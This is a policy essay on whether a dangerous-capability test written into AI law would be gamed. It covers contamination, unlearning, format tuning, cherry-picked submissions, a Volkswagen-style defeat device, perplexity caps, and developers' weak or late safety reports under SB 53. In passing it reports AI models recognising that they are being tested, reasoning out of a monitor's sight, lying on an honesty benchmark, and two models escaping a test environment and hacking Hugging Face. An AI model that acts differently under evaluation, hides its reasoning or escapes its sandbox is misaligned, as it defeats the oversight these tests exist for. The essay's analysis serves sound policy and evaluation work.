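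## Would a test named in law be gamed?

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. "Goodhart's law" now usually refers to the broader idea that a measure becomes less informative when people have a reason to aim at it. For example, a school judged only on exam results may teach its pupils little except how to pass exams.

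A developer could game a test by training on its questions, tuning a model to its format, submitting a special version of the model, or influencing the test's design. Most of the evidence on gaming comes from companies that wanted high scores. On a dangerous-capability evaluation a developer would want a low score, so some of these methods would have to be adapted to lower scores instead of raising them.

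### Training on the questions

A model that saw a test's questions during training may simply remember the answers, which is called contamination. A team at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, looked for this problem in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wrote about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, and gave models both sets. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that could more easily reproduce GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization explained part of the gap.

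Deliberate contamination can raise scores much more. In 2023 Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a small model on reworded test questions, and it matched GPT-4, then the leading model, on several benchmarks. The usual checks for copied text didn't catch the reworded questions.

Research on "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, shows that a model could score low on a test and still have most of that knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a public set of questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons, along with an unlearning method. The method cut one small model's score on the biology questions from 64% to 31%, when guessing would give 25%. Łucki and colleagues later found that extra training on as few as ten unrelated examples brought back most of the knowledge. Nobody in this research was trying to cheat, and a developer that used such a method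 before running the Pipette Test could likewise get a low score and sincerely believe that the model was safe.

### Tuning to the format

A developer can also train a model on the kind of task in the test without using the actual questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) found that newer models scored higher than older ones on two popular benchmarks, even after allowing for the computing power used to train them. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks.

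Such practice isn't necessarily dishonest, since people also practise for exams. It becomes a problem if the law treats the score as a measure of something broader. A developer could train a model to refuse multiple-choice questions about viruses. The model would then do badly on the Pipette Test but could still help a user who described a laboratory problem in ordinary conversation.

### Submitting a special version

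*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, and their scores differed by 17 points, so a company could gain from repeated attempts even if its versions were equally good. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said any developer could test models before release.

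Meta also took second place on the site with an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

The same approach would help a developer meet a pass mark. Suppose a model's versions average 33 on the Pipette Test, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the law forbids releasing any version that scores above 30. A single version has about a 16% chance of passing. If the developer makes ten versions and submits the one with the lowest score, its chance of passing is 82% (1 − 0.84<sup>10</sup>). The law could prevent this by requiring the developer to report every attempt and to release only the version it tested.

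### Volkswagen's test software

A product can also change its behaviour during a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. American regulators measured pollution from cars driven on rollers in a laboratory, at a published pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, software in the diesel cars used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to recognise the test. It ran the pollution controls fully in the laboratory and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

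A small team at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while the BMW mostly stayed within it. The team published its results in 2014, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

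The fixed test made the deception possible, but other parts of the law helped to end it. American law already banned "defeat devices", so Volkswagen had broken the law even though its cars passed the test. The university team could also compare its road measurements with the law's fixed limit. The European Union later added a compulsory road test whose route and traffic carmakers can't predict exactly.

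An AI developer could write similar software to recognise the Pipette Test. A ban on defeat devices would be harder to apply to a model that behaved differently in tests without anyone intending it to.

### Helping to design the test

Companies may not need to cheat on a test if they can influence what it measures. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) points out that the companies selling AI also design and promote many of its evaluations. The results serve as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation. Officials often treat these evaluations like technical standards, but most AI evaluations lack the procedures that standards bodies normally have for reaching agreement and hearing objections.

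Established standards bodies can be gamed too. Abdu and Jacobs cite research on companies that sought influence by funding studies and placing people on committees, or that favoured complicated standards because these kept out competitors. Their essay analyses how companies and governments talk about evaluation, and doesn't show that any developer weakened a particular dangerous-capability evaluation.

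Funding can give a company influence even when the test is sound. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the questions and answers. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built it, disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch was keeping some of them from OpenAI, but until the disclosure, outsiders could not take the arrangement into account.

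Abdu and Jacobs want governments to decide what counts as acceptable before anyone designs the test, with help from specialists in the relevant harm and the people it affects. This would make it harder for a company to define safety as whatever its model already does well. It would also take time, which is a serious drawback for tests of hacking ability, since these can stop being useful within months.

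### The dispute over perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed comparing developers by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and doesn't depend on a list of test questions. Developers would agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki proposed a voluntary commitment, but a legislature could write the same kind of limit into law.

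A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = (1/p<sub>1</sub> × 1/p<sub>2</sub> × … × 1/p<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup>

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of the inverses is 2 × 4 × 8 × 4 = 256, and its fourth root, the perplexity, is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model would have a lower perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of the perplexity, called the loss, which here is ln 4, or about 1.39.

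OpenAI measured its models' loss on a private sample of its own code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

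Perplexity has advantages for a regulator. It summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and, unlike many benchmarks, it hasn't saturated. Developers can also measure it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They would then have a warning before reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers and successful actions.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit, the first being that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports the figures he used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

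| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A law that banned models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a model with a high loss may be capable too, so perplexity is a poor test for ruling capabilities out.

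Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the loss. They could change how training ends or train partly for a different objective, which would make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by doing this. A company could get a worse score on a broad capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the result.

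A developer could also change the perplexity by changing how the text is divided into tokens. In the example above, the model gave the whole text a probability of 1/256. If the developer divided the same text into two longer tokens and the model still gave it that probability, the perplexity would be 16 (256<sup>1/2</sup>). With eight shorter tokens, it would be 2. A regulator could remove this particular problem by calculating perplexity per character instead of per token.

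*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite, because it would give that letter zero probability. An auditor would notice this at once, but might miss a subtler version or be unable to say whether an unusual training method counted as gaming.

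Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in harmful ways. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. This evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly concedes, because it covers only four models and the largest was also the most likely to recognise that it was in a test. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down where a monitor can read it.

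Kaplan's first objection is the strongest, although it applies more to a law that named perplexity alone than to Pachocki's proposal, which included other measurements. Pachocki also acknowledged that perplexity misses later training and is hard to compare between companies. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because it would slow development somewhat and auditors can check a number more easily than a general promise of safety. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

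Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. A regulator could likewise use perplexity to decide which models to examine early.

Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in the same exchange that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, which is the threshold in California's SB 53. A company could now stay near the frontier while keeping many of its models below that threshold. Anthropic doesn't appear to be gaming the law, since it has asked for a lower threshold.

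Kaplan's point about cost also applies to dangerous-capability evaluations. Few customers would miss a model's ability to answer the Pipette Test, so a developer could lower that score without losing much business. Hacking ability is harder to remove because it overlaps with ordinary programming, which customers pay for. A biology test named in law may therefore be easier to game than a cyber test.

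### What secrecy and rotation cost

Keeping the questions secret is the simplest defence against training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. In 2024, Gema and colleagues checked a sample of questions from the public benchmark MMLU and found errors, such as a wrong answer marked as correct, in 57% of those on virology. If those questions had been secret and a law had relied on them, developers would have had no way to discover the errors.

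A secret test can also be unfair to the company that fails it. In 2017 a federal judge allowed Houston's teachers to pursue a claim against their school district, which had used secret software to rate them and could dismiss those with low ratings. The teachers argued that they couldn't check whether their scores were right, and the district later settled. A developer barred from releasing a model because of a secret test could make a similar argument. A court or an independent expert could inspect the questions in private. That would protect the developer but wouldn't help outside researchers.

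A rotating bank allows more scrutiny because the agency can publish questions as it retires them. New York has required the publishers of university admission tests to disclose past questions since 1979. But the agency would have to keep paying experts to write new questions and check that they were as hard as the old ones. Some questions about biological weapons would be too dangerous to publish even after retirement.

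Random selection limits the damage from a leak. Suppose a developer gets hold of 200 questions and trains a model to fail them, and the model would otherwise score 40. If those questions are the whole test, the score falls to 0. If the agency draws 200 questions at random from a bank of 2,000, the developer will have seen only about 20 of them, and the score falls to about 36. But some draws will be harder than others, so one model could pass while an equally capable one fails. Random selection also gives little protection if the developer writes the question bank, as companies can under China's standard for generative AI.

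If the government runs the tests, the company no longer controls the questions or chooses which attempts count. This works less well if the agency sends its questions to the company's servers, where staff could record them. The agency would need a copy of the model or a secure place to run it. It should also test the public product without identifying itself, to catch a company that submitted a special version. The drawback is that a few officials would decide what counts as dangerous. Abdu and Jacobs warn that a technical test can conceal choices about whose safety matters, and a secret government test would conceal them especially well.

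### One public test or many private choices

A single public test attracts more deliberate gaming because every developer knows in advance what the test will be, and a trick that works for one company can work for all of them. If the law also sets a pass mark, a small change in the score can be worth a great deal of money.

Developers who choose their own tests have less need to game them. A company could run ten different tests and rely on the one with the most reassuring result. Abdu and Jacobs argue that companies across the field can choose evaluations strategically because there is so little agreement on what makes a good one. A rule requiring companies to publish every result would help, but a company could still avoid running the tests it expected to do badly on.

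Letting developers choose their own tests is therefore probably easier to exploit than a common test, at least if the agency keeps the questions secret and the law bans evasion. Gaming a common test takes some effort and can leave traces. Researchers could write a closely matched version of GSM8K because everyone used the original, and the West Virginia team could recognise excessive pollution because every car had to meet the same limit. If each carmaker had chosen its own test, Volkswagen could have picked one that its cars passed without special software.

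## Do developers choose weaker tests when the law leaves the method open?

The public record contains little direct evidence that any developer chose a test because it was weak, although a company that picks its own tests can pick convenient ones. Since 2025 that record has included detailed safety reports, several disputes over broken promises and two outside scorecards. It contains many unexplained conclusions and some choices that suited the developers making them.

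### What would count as evidence

Four kinds of behaviour would support the charge:

- A company drops or changes a test after a bad result.
- It runs a test and withholds the result.
- It makes little effort to draw out a model's ability, but presents the score as the model's limit.
- Outside testers find more dangerous ability than the company reported.

Each of these can also have an innocent explanation. A company may drop a test because every model now passes it, and outsiders may get a higher score because they had more time. The charge is more convincing if the company knew of a better method and rejected it without giving a reason.

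Easy questions tend to make a model look more dangerous than it is, so a company that wanted its model to look safe would gain more from running a hard test badly than from choosing an easy one.

### Conclusions without reasons

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch, June 2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results but usually didn't explain why those results meant that a model was safe. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI considered the fourth close to saturation. The company concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, but it didn't say what result would have shown that they had reached that point.

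In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist McCaslin helped write for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave at least some of the information. None included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what result would have disproved the company's conclusion. The best-documented test in the Gemini report fully or partly met only 5 of the 19 applicable criteria. These companies were among the most open at the time, so the average developer probably reported less.

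Some of the omissions made a model look safer. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of six tests, and chance might explain the differences on the other three. One test favoured the model because the experts had taken a harder version. Google may still have been right that the model could not reliably help with the key stages of making a weapon, but readers could not tell from its chart that this conclusion rested on judgement rather than low scores.

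In a second case, OpenAI used a test format that did not show o3's improvement over the older o1, but SecureBio, which built the test, published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report came out. OpenAI ran the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question, and both models scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested them in a harder format, where they had to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. In the same report, OpenAI changed another test from multiple choice to open questions and explained the change clearly.

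### Tests run with little effort

Stein-Perlman also collected cases of poor elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic recorded a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6. METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24, so the difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain why.

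In a more extreme case, other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests could not have established that. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated it as about 0.72 after allowing several attempts at each task.

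Anthropic came closest to changing a test's status after an unwelcome result. In its report on Sonnet 3.7, it considered one of its biology tests saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In the Claude 4 report, it used the test again, said its models were below the threshold, and didn't mention its earlier view. Anthropic had also planned to give models ten attempts at AI research tasks, reasoning that a 10% success rate can usually be improved, but it gave them one.

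All these choices made models look less capable. A company acting in its own interest would want that result, but carelessness would also produce it, because poor elicitation almost always lowers a score. The direction of the errors therefore doesn't show whether they were deliberate. Stein-Perlman also describes the examples as cherry-picked, since the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison.

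Practice at the leading companies has since improved. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if GPT-5.5 solved it within 12 attempts, and Meta allowed its Muse Spark model up to 30 attempts on one benchmark. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also tested versions of their models with the training to refuse harmful requests reduced or removed. The EU Code's rules on elicitation may have encouraged this, but no law required these companies to allow a particular number of attempts.

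### What the two scorecards found

For the index, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies from A+ to F on evidence available by 3 June. The table gives their grades for risk assessment and what each company reported about its leading model. The five risk areas are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and manipulation of people.

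| Company and model | Risk areas with reported tests, out of five | Outside testing before release | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | UK AISI | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 4 | UK AISI, CAISI and three other organisations | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | Three organisations | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 4 | Several organisations | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | 4 | None reported | D- |
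| Z.ai, GLM-5 | 0 | None | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | 0 | None reported | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | 0 | None reported | F |
| Mistral, Large 3 | 0 | None reported | F |

The differences between companies are larger than any dispute about methods. Five companies tested for most of the listed dangers, and four published no dangerous-capability results. A company with an empty entry may still have run tests, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation, but it left the grading to the panel.

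None of the nine companies in the table reported a human uplift trial on the model in question, and none reported having an independent expert check the quality of its own evaluations. The lack of reported trials is weak evidence of lenient testing, because a good trial is too slow and expensive to repeat for every release. The lack of reported reviews is harder to excuse, because a review of existing evaluations costs far less than a laboratory trial and would catch many of the problems that Reed and colleagues found.

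Outside testing also has limits that the table doesn't show. OpenAI's outside testers need its approval to publish results from before release, and both OpenAI and Google have the final say over what appears in their own reports. Outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after many OpenAI staff had begun to use the model. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports across the field leave out the testers' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access.

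*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures openness, not the quality of testing. It found that companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but give too little detail about their methods, seldom involve third parties, and make results hard to reproduce. Companies that had signed the EU Code scored above the average. The Code may have made them more open, or companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one.

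### Late reports

Some companies have released models before publishing a safety report, or without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short first model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

Deep Think, a mode that lets Google's model reason for longer, is a more complicated case. Gallagher describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such promises. Google's framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Google updated Deep Think on 12 February 2026, and the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, compared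 with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google's further tests had confirmed the model was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along.

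Google did test the newer model, which partly answers the criticism. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card reports tests for dangerous capabilities in Deep Think mode. The model reached the company's alert threshold for hacking, though not the more serious level above it, and did worse in Deep Think mode than without it. The card doesn't show that Google finished these tests before 12 February, and if Gallagher's inference is correct, the public couldn't see the results for a week. That would be a failure to disclose the results promptly, and possibly to test in time, but not the choice of an easier test.

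### When a company sets its own pass mark

xAI is the nearest thing to an experiment with a named test, because it wrote one into its own framework. In August 2025 the company committed itself not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a public benchmark for honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. The company argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it carries out tasks by itself, as coding models do.

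A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Even on 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so this result can't show that the model's true rate was below the limit. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of xAI's model card, deception had increased since the previous model and xAI assigned no risk level.

xAI didn't weaken the test or hide the score. It decided that the result had no consequences. The explicit number didn't stop the release, but it let outsiders see the problem at once. They would have found it much harder to challenge a promise to release only models that were "sufficiently honest".

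OpenAI had a similar dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released in February 2026 and was the first model it classified as High in cyber capability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, and that the company released the model without them. Fortune (2026) reported the group's claim that this broke SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

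OpenAI rejected that reading but accepted that the wording was ambiguous. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work alone for long periods. Gallagher reports that OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the original wording was clear. OpenAI had again published an unwelcome result, and the dispute was over what it had to do next.

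### SB 53 in its first year

There appears to have been no public resolution of the OpenAI dispute and no penalty under SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex arose this way, when a watchdog compared two of OpenAI's public documents.

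Late changes to the bill had made enforcement harder. An analysis from the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and allowed misleading statements if a company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company with an ambiguous framework could use that exception to defend its statements about compliance, but not a failure to follow the framework. Another amendment kept risk assessments of models used internally out of public reports. The state receives summaries of these assessments in confidence, so outsiders can't judge that part of the companies' testing.

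The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI; and loss of control, with tiers for rating a model's capabilities. Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than that policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework.

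Anthropic kept the stronger policy and continued to publish detailed reports, so this wasn't necessarily a retreat in practice. But California can't penalise the company for breaking the parts of that policy that go beyond the compliance framework. Any law that turns a company's own promises into legal duties gives the company a reason to promise less, even if it tests just as carefully as before.

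The law did not cover the most serious known incident of the year. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California decided the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI later asked the state to extend the law to models still in training. A test named in the law would also have missed these models if it applied only at release.

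How much detail a framework must contain is still an open question. Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and colleagues, in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, list it among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. They defend the basic arrangement, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence while public bodies verify it, but think California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. The first year mostly lacked verification. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), based on the text of the law, similarly considers the law a limited foundation.

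Europe doesn't yet offer much of a comparison, because the Commission couldn't enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, after the cut-off for the AI Safety Index. The European record before then shows how companies behaved when they had duties but faced no fines.

### Companies that reported bad news

The leading companies often report failures, which they would seldom do if they routinely picked tests to pass them. Anthropic could not be confident that Claude Opus 4.7 lacked the ability to help with known biological or chemical weapons, so it kept its stronger safeguards. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in both biological and cyber capability. Meta found that Muse Spark, without safeguards, met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and added protections before release.

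Some companies also paid for tests that no law required. Anthropic ran two uplift trials in biology on Opus 4.6, one with PhD-level experts. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund a laboratory uplift trial with novices, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the models tested.

Outside testers have sometimes agreed with a company's own results. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than earlier models, but not severely so. Apollo Research found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. This agreement is limited evidence because OpenAI controlled what its report included. AISI's results on Zero Energy supported OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking. Those results are stronger evidence because AISI is a government body and published them itself.

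The company could respond to each of these adverse findings with safeguards and still release the model in some form. Companies have become less willing to accept a finding that would force them to stop. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Some of the new promises depend on what competitors do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the grading panel, said in a statement from the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems even if this is "demonstrably unsafe". That is his interpretation of the new policies, and the companies would dispute it.

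### Five explanations for the same record

Secrecy about hazardous detail explains the least. It is a good reason to withhold questions about making weapons, such as those in Anthropic's private 33-question test on bioweapons, but not to leave out experts' average scores, the number of test runs or the margin of error. Under STREAM, a company can also get credit for information it withholds on security grounds if a third party vouches for it.

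Commercial secrecy, which has nothing to do with weapons, also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a model saw a test's questions during training. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the transparency index, Anthropic earned 3 of the first 17 points, all of which concern training data. It repeatedly described the missing information as proprietary.

Haste could explain the late reports and some of the poor elicitation. Reed and colleagues note that companies sometimes test under severe time pressure before a release. An honest but hurried company should be willing to correct its mistakes afterwards, as Google did when it recalculated its AI research score. But a company is partly responsible for its haste, since it sets its own release date.

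Real disagreement about method explains OpenAI's choice of format for the virology test. It may also explain why some companies counted one attempt and others several, since researchers can reasonably differ on whether a model's usual or best performance matters more. But a company that has thought about the question can give its reasons in a sentence or two, so disagreement doesn't explain a failure to give any.

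Weak incentives best explain the disputes over consequences. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its rivals continued. Karnofsky doesn't believe that the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but his account is insider testimony that the prospect of having to slow down can influence how a company reads its results.

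The evidence for poor reporting is much stronger than the evidence for deliberately weak testing. There is also evidence that companies run a reasonable test, publish the result and then interpret their own rules in their favour, a problem that the debate about naming tests tends to overlook. Companies could still often be choosing weak tests deliberately, because a company that quietly avoided a test it expected to do badly on would leave no public trace. Outsiders know least about the four companies that have published no results.

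### Would named tests have helped?

A law that specified the test and the reporting format would have prevented some of the reporting problems. If every developer had been required to run the same virology test and publish experts' scores beside the model's, readers could have compared o3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro directly, even without a pass mark. Such a law would have done little about Meta's 5% result, because a company can run a required test as badly as one it chose itself.

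The most urgent change for the companies that published no results would be a duty to test for the main dangers and disclose what they find. Naming the tests in law would make an empty report easier to spot, but naming the risks would probably be enough.

The disputes over xAI and OpenAI show a need for rules that specify which models they cover and what a developer must do after a bad result. Both points were unclear in each case, even though xAI already had a named test with a pass mark and OpenAI had already classified a result as High. If a statute set a limit of 30 on the Pipette Test for any model "intended for scientific use", for example, a developer whose model scored 71 could still release it by calling it a coding assistant.

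## Would naming the tests make compliance cheaper and more certain?

After disputes like those over xAI and OpenAI, companies and regulators have reasons to want clearer law. Suppose a statute required every developer to run the Pipette Test on each new frontier model and send in the score within 30 days. A company's lawyers would know at once what to do. To prove a violation, the regulator would only have to show that no score had arrived. If the statute instead required developers to test "adequately", the regulator would need experts to explain what adequate testing involves, and the company would hire its own experts to dispute their account.

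A named test would also stop a company from gaining an advantage by choosing an easier test than its rivals, though developers' scores would be comparable only if they put similar effort into the test. Smaller companies could comply without paying lawyers to interpret the word "adequate", but few of them have frontier duties at present, because the heaviest duties in the American state laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

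In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) agree that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce. They still recommend starting mainly with broad principles under close supervision, and adding rules as regulators learn more. They base this partly on the assumptions that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed requirements, and that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong. Frontier developers can afford lawyers, but uncertainty can also work in their favour, as it did in OpenAI's dispute over its framework.

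### Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is an influential economic analysis of this choice. The content of a rule is set before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 mph. The content of a standard, in this legal sense, is settled afterwards, as when a court decides whether a driver's speed was excessive. A named test is a rule, and an open testing duty is closer to a standard.

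Rules usually cost more to create than standards, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to work out what the law expects, and a court or regulator has to decide the question again later. People are also more likely to follow a law when they can cheaply find out how it applies to them. A rule is therefore worth its higher initial cost when the same situation comes up often. For example, thousands of drivers may use a road every day, so one study of its safe speed replaces many separate judgements.

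For AI tests, the trade-off comes down to the number of models that developers test before the test goes out of date, n. Naming the test is cheaper if:

n > (W<sub>named</sub> − W<sub>open</sub>) / (A<sub>open</sub> − A<sub>named</sub>)

Suppose it costs $3 million to develop and adopt a biology test, but only $200,000 to write an open duty that names no test. Suppose also that the company and the regulator together spend $50,000 per model applying the named test, or $250,000 per model applying the open duty. The named test costs $2.8 million more up front and saves $200,000 per model, so it saves money overall if developers use it on more than 14 models.

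In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) estimates that there are roughly five frontier developers. If each tests four models a year, a test that stays useful for a year covers 20 models and pays for itself, while one that lasts six months covers only ten and doesn't. The costs are invented, but the example shows why a hacking test that stops being useful within months is a poor candidate for a detailed rule, even if it is an excellent test.

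With only five companies to oversee, a regulator could also tell each one before a release whether its testing plan is good enough, which would be impractical with millions of drivers. Each company would know in advance whether it complied, as it would under a rule, and the regulator would not have to choose one test for the whole industry.

### The European presumption of conformity

EU law offers companies certainty through harmonised standards, the EU's officially listed technical standards. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. A company may use another method, but must then show that the method satisfies the law.

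If a harmonised standard included the Pipette Test, a developer could run the test as the standard described without worrying whether it had chosen the right one. But it would lose the presumption of conformity on that point if it switched to a better test.

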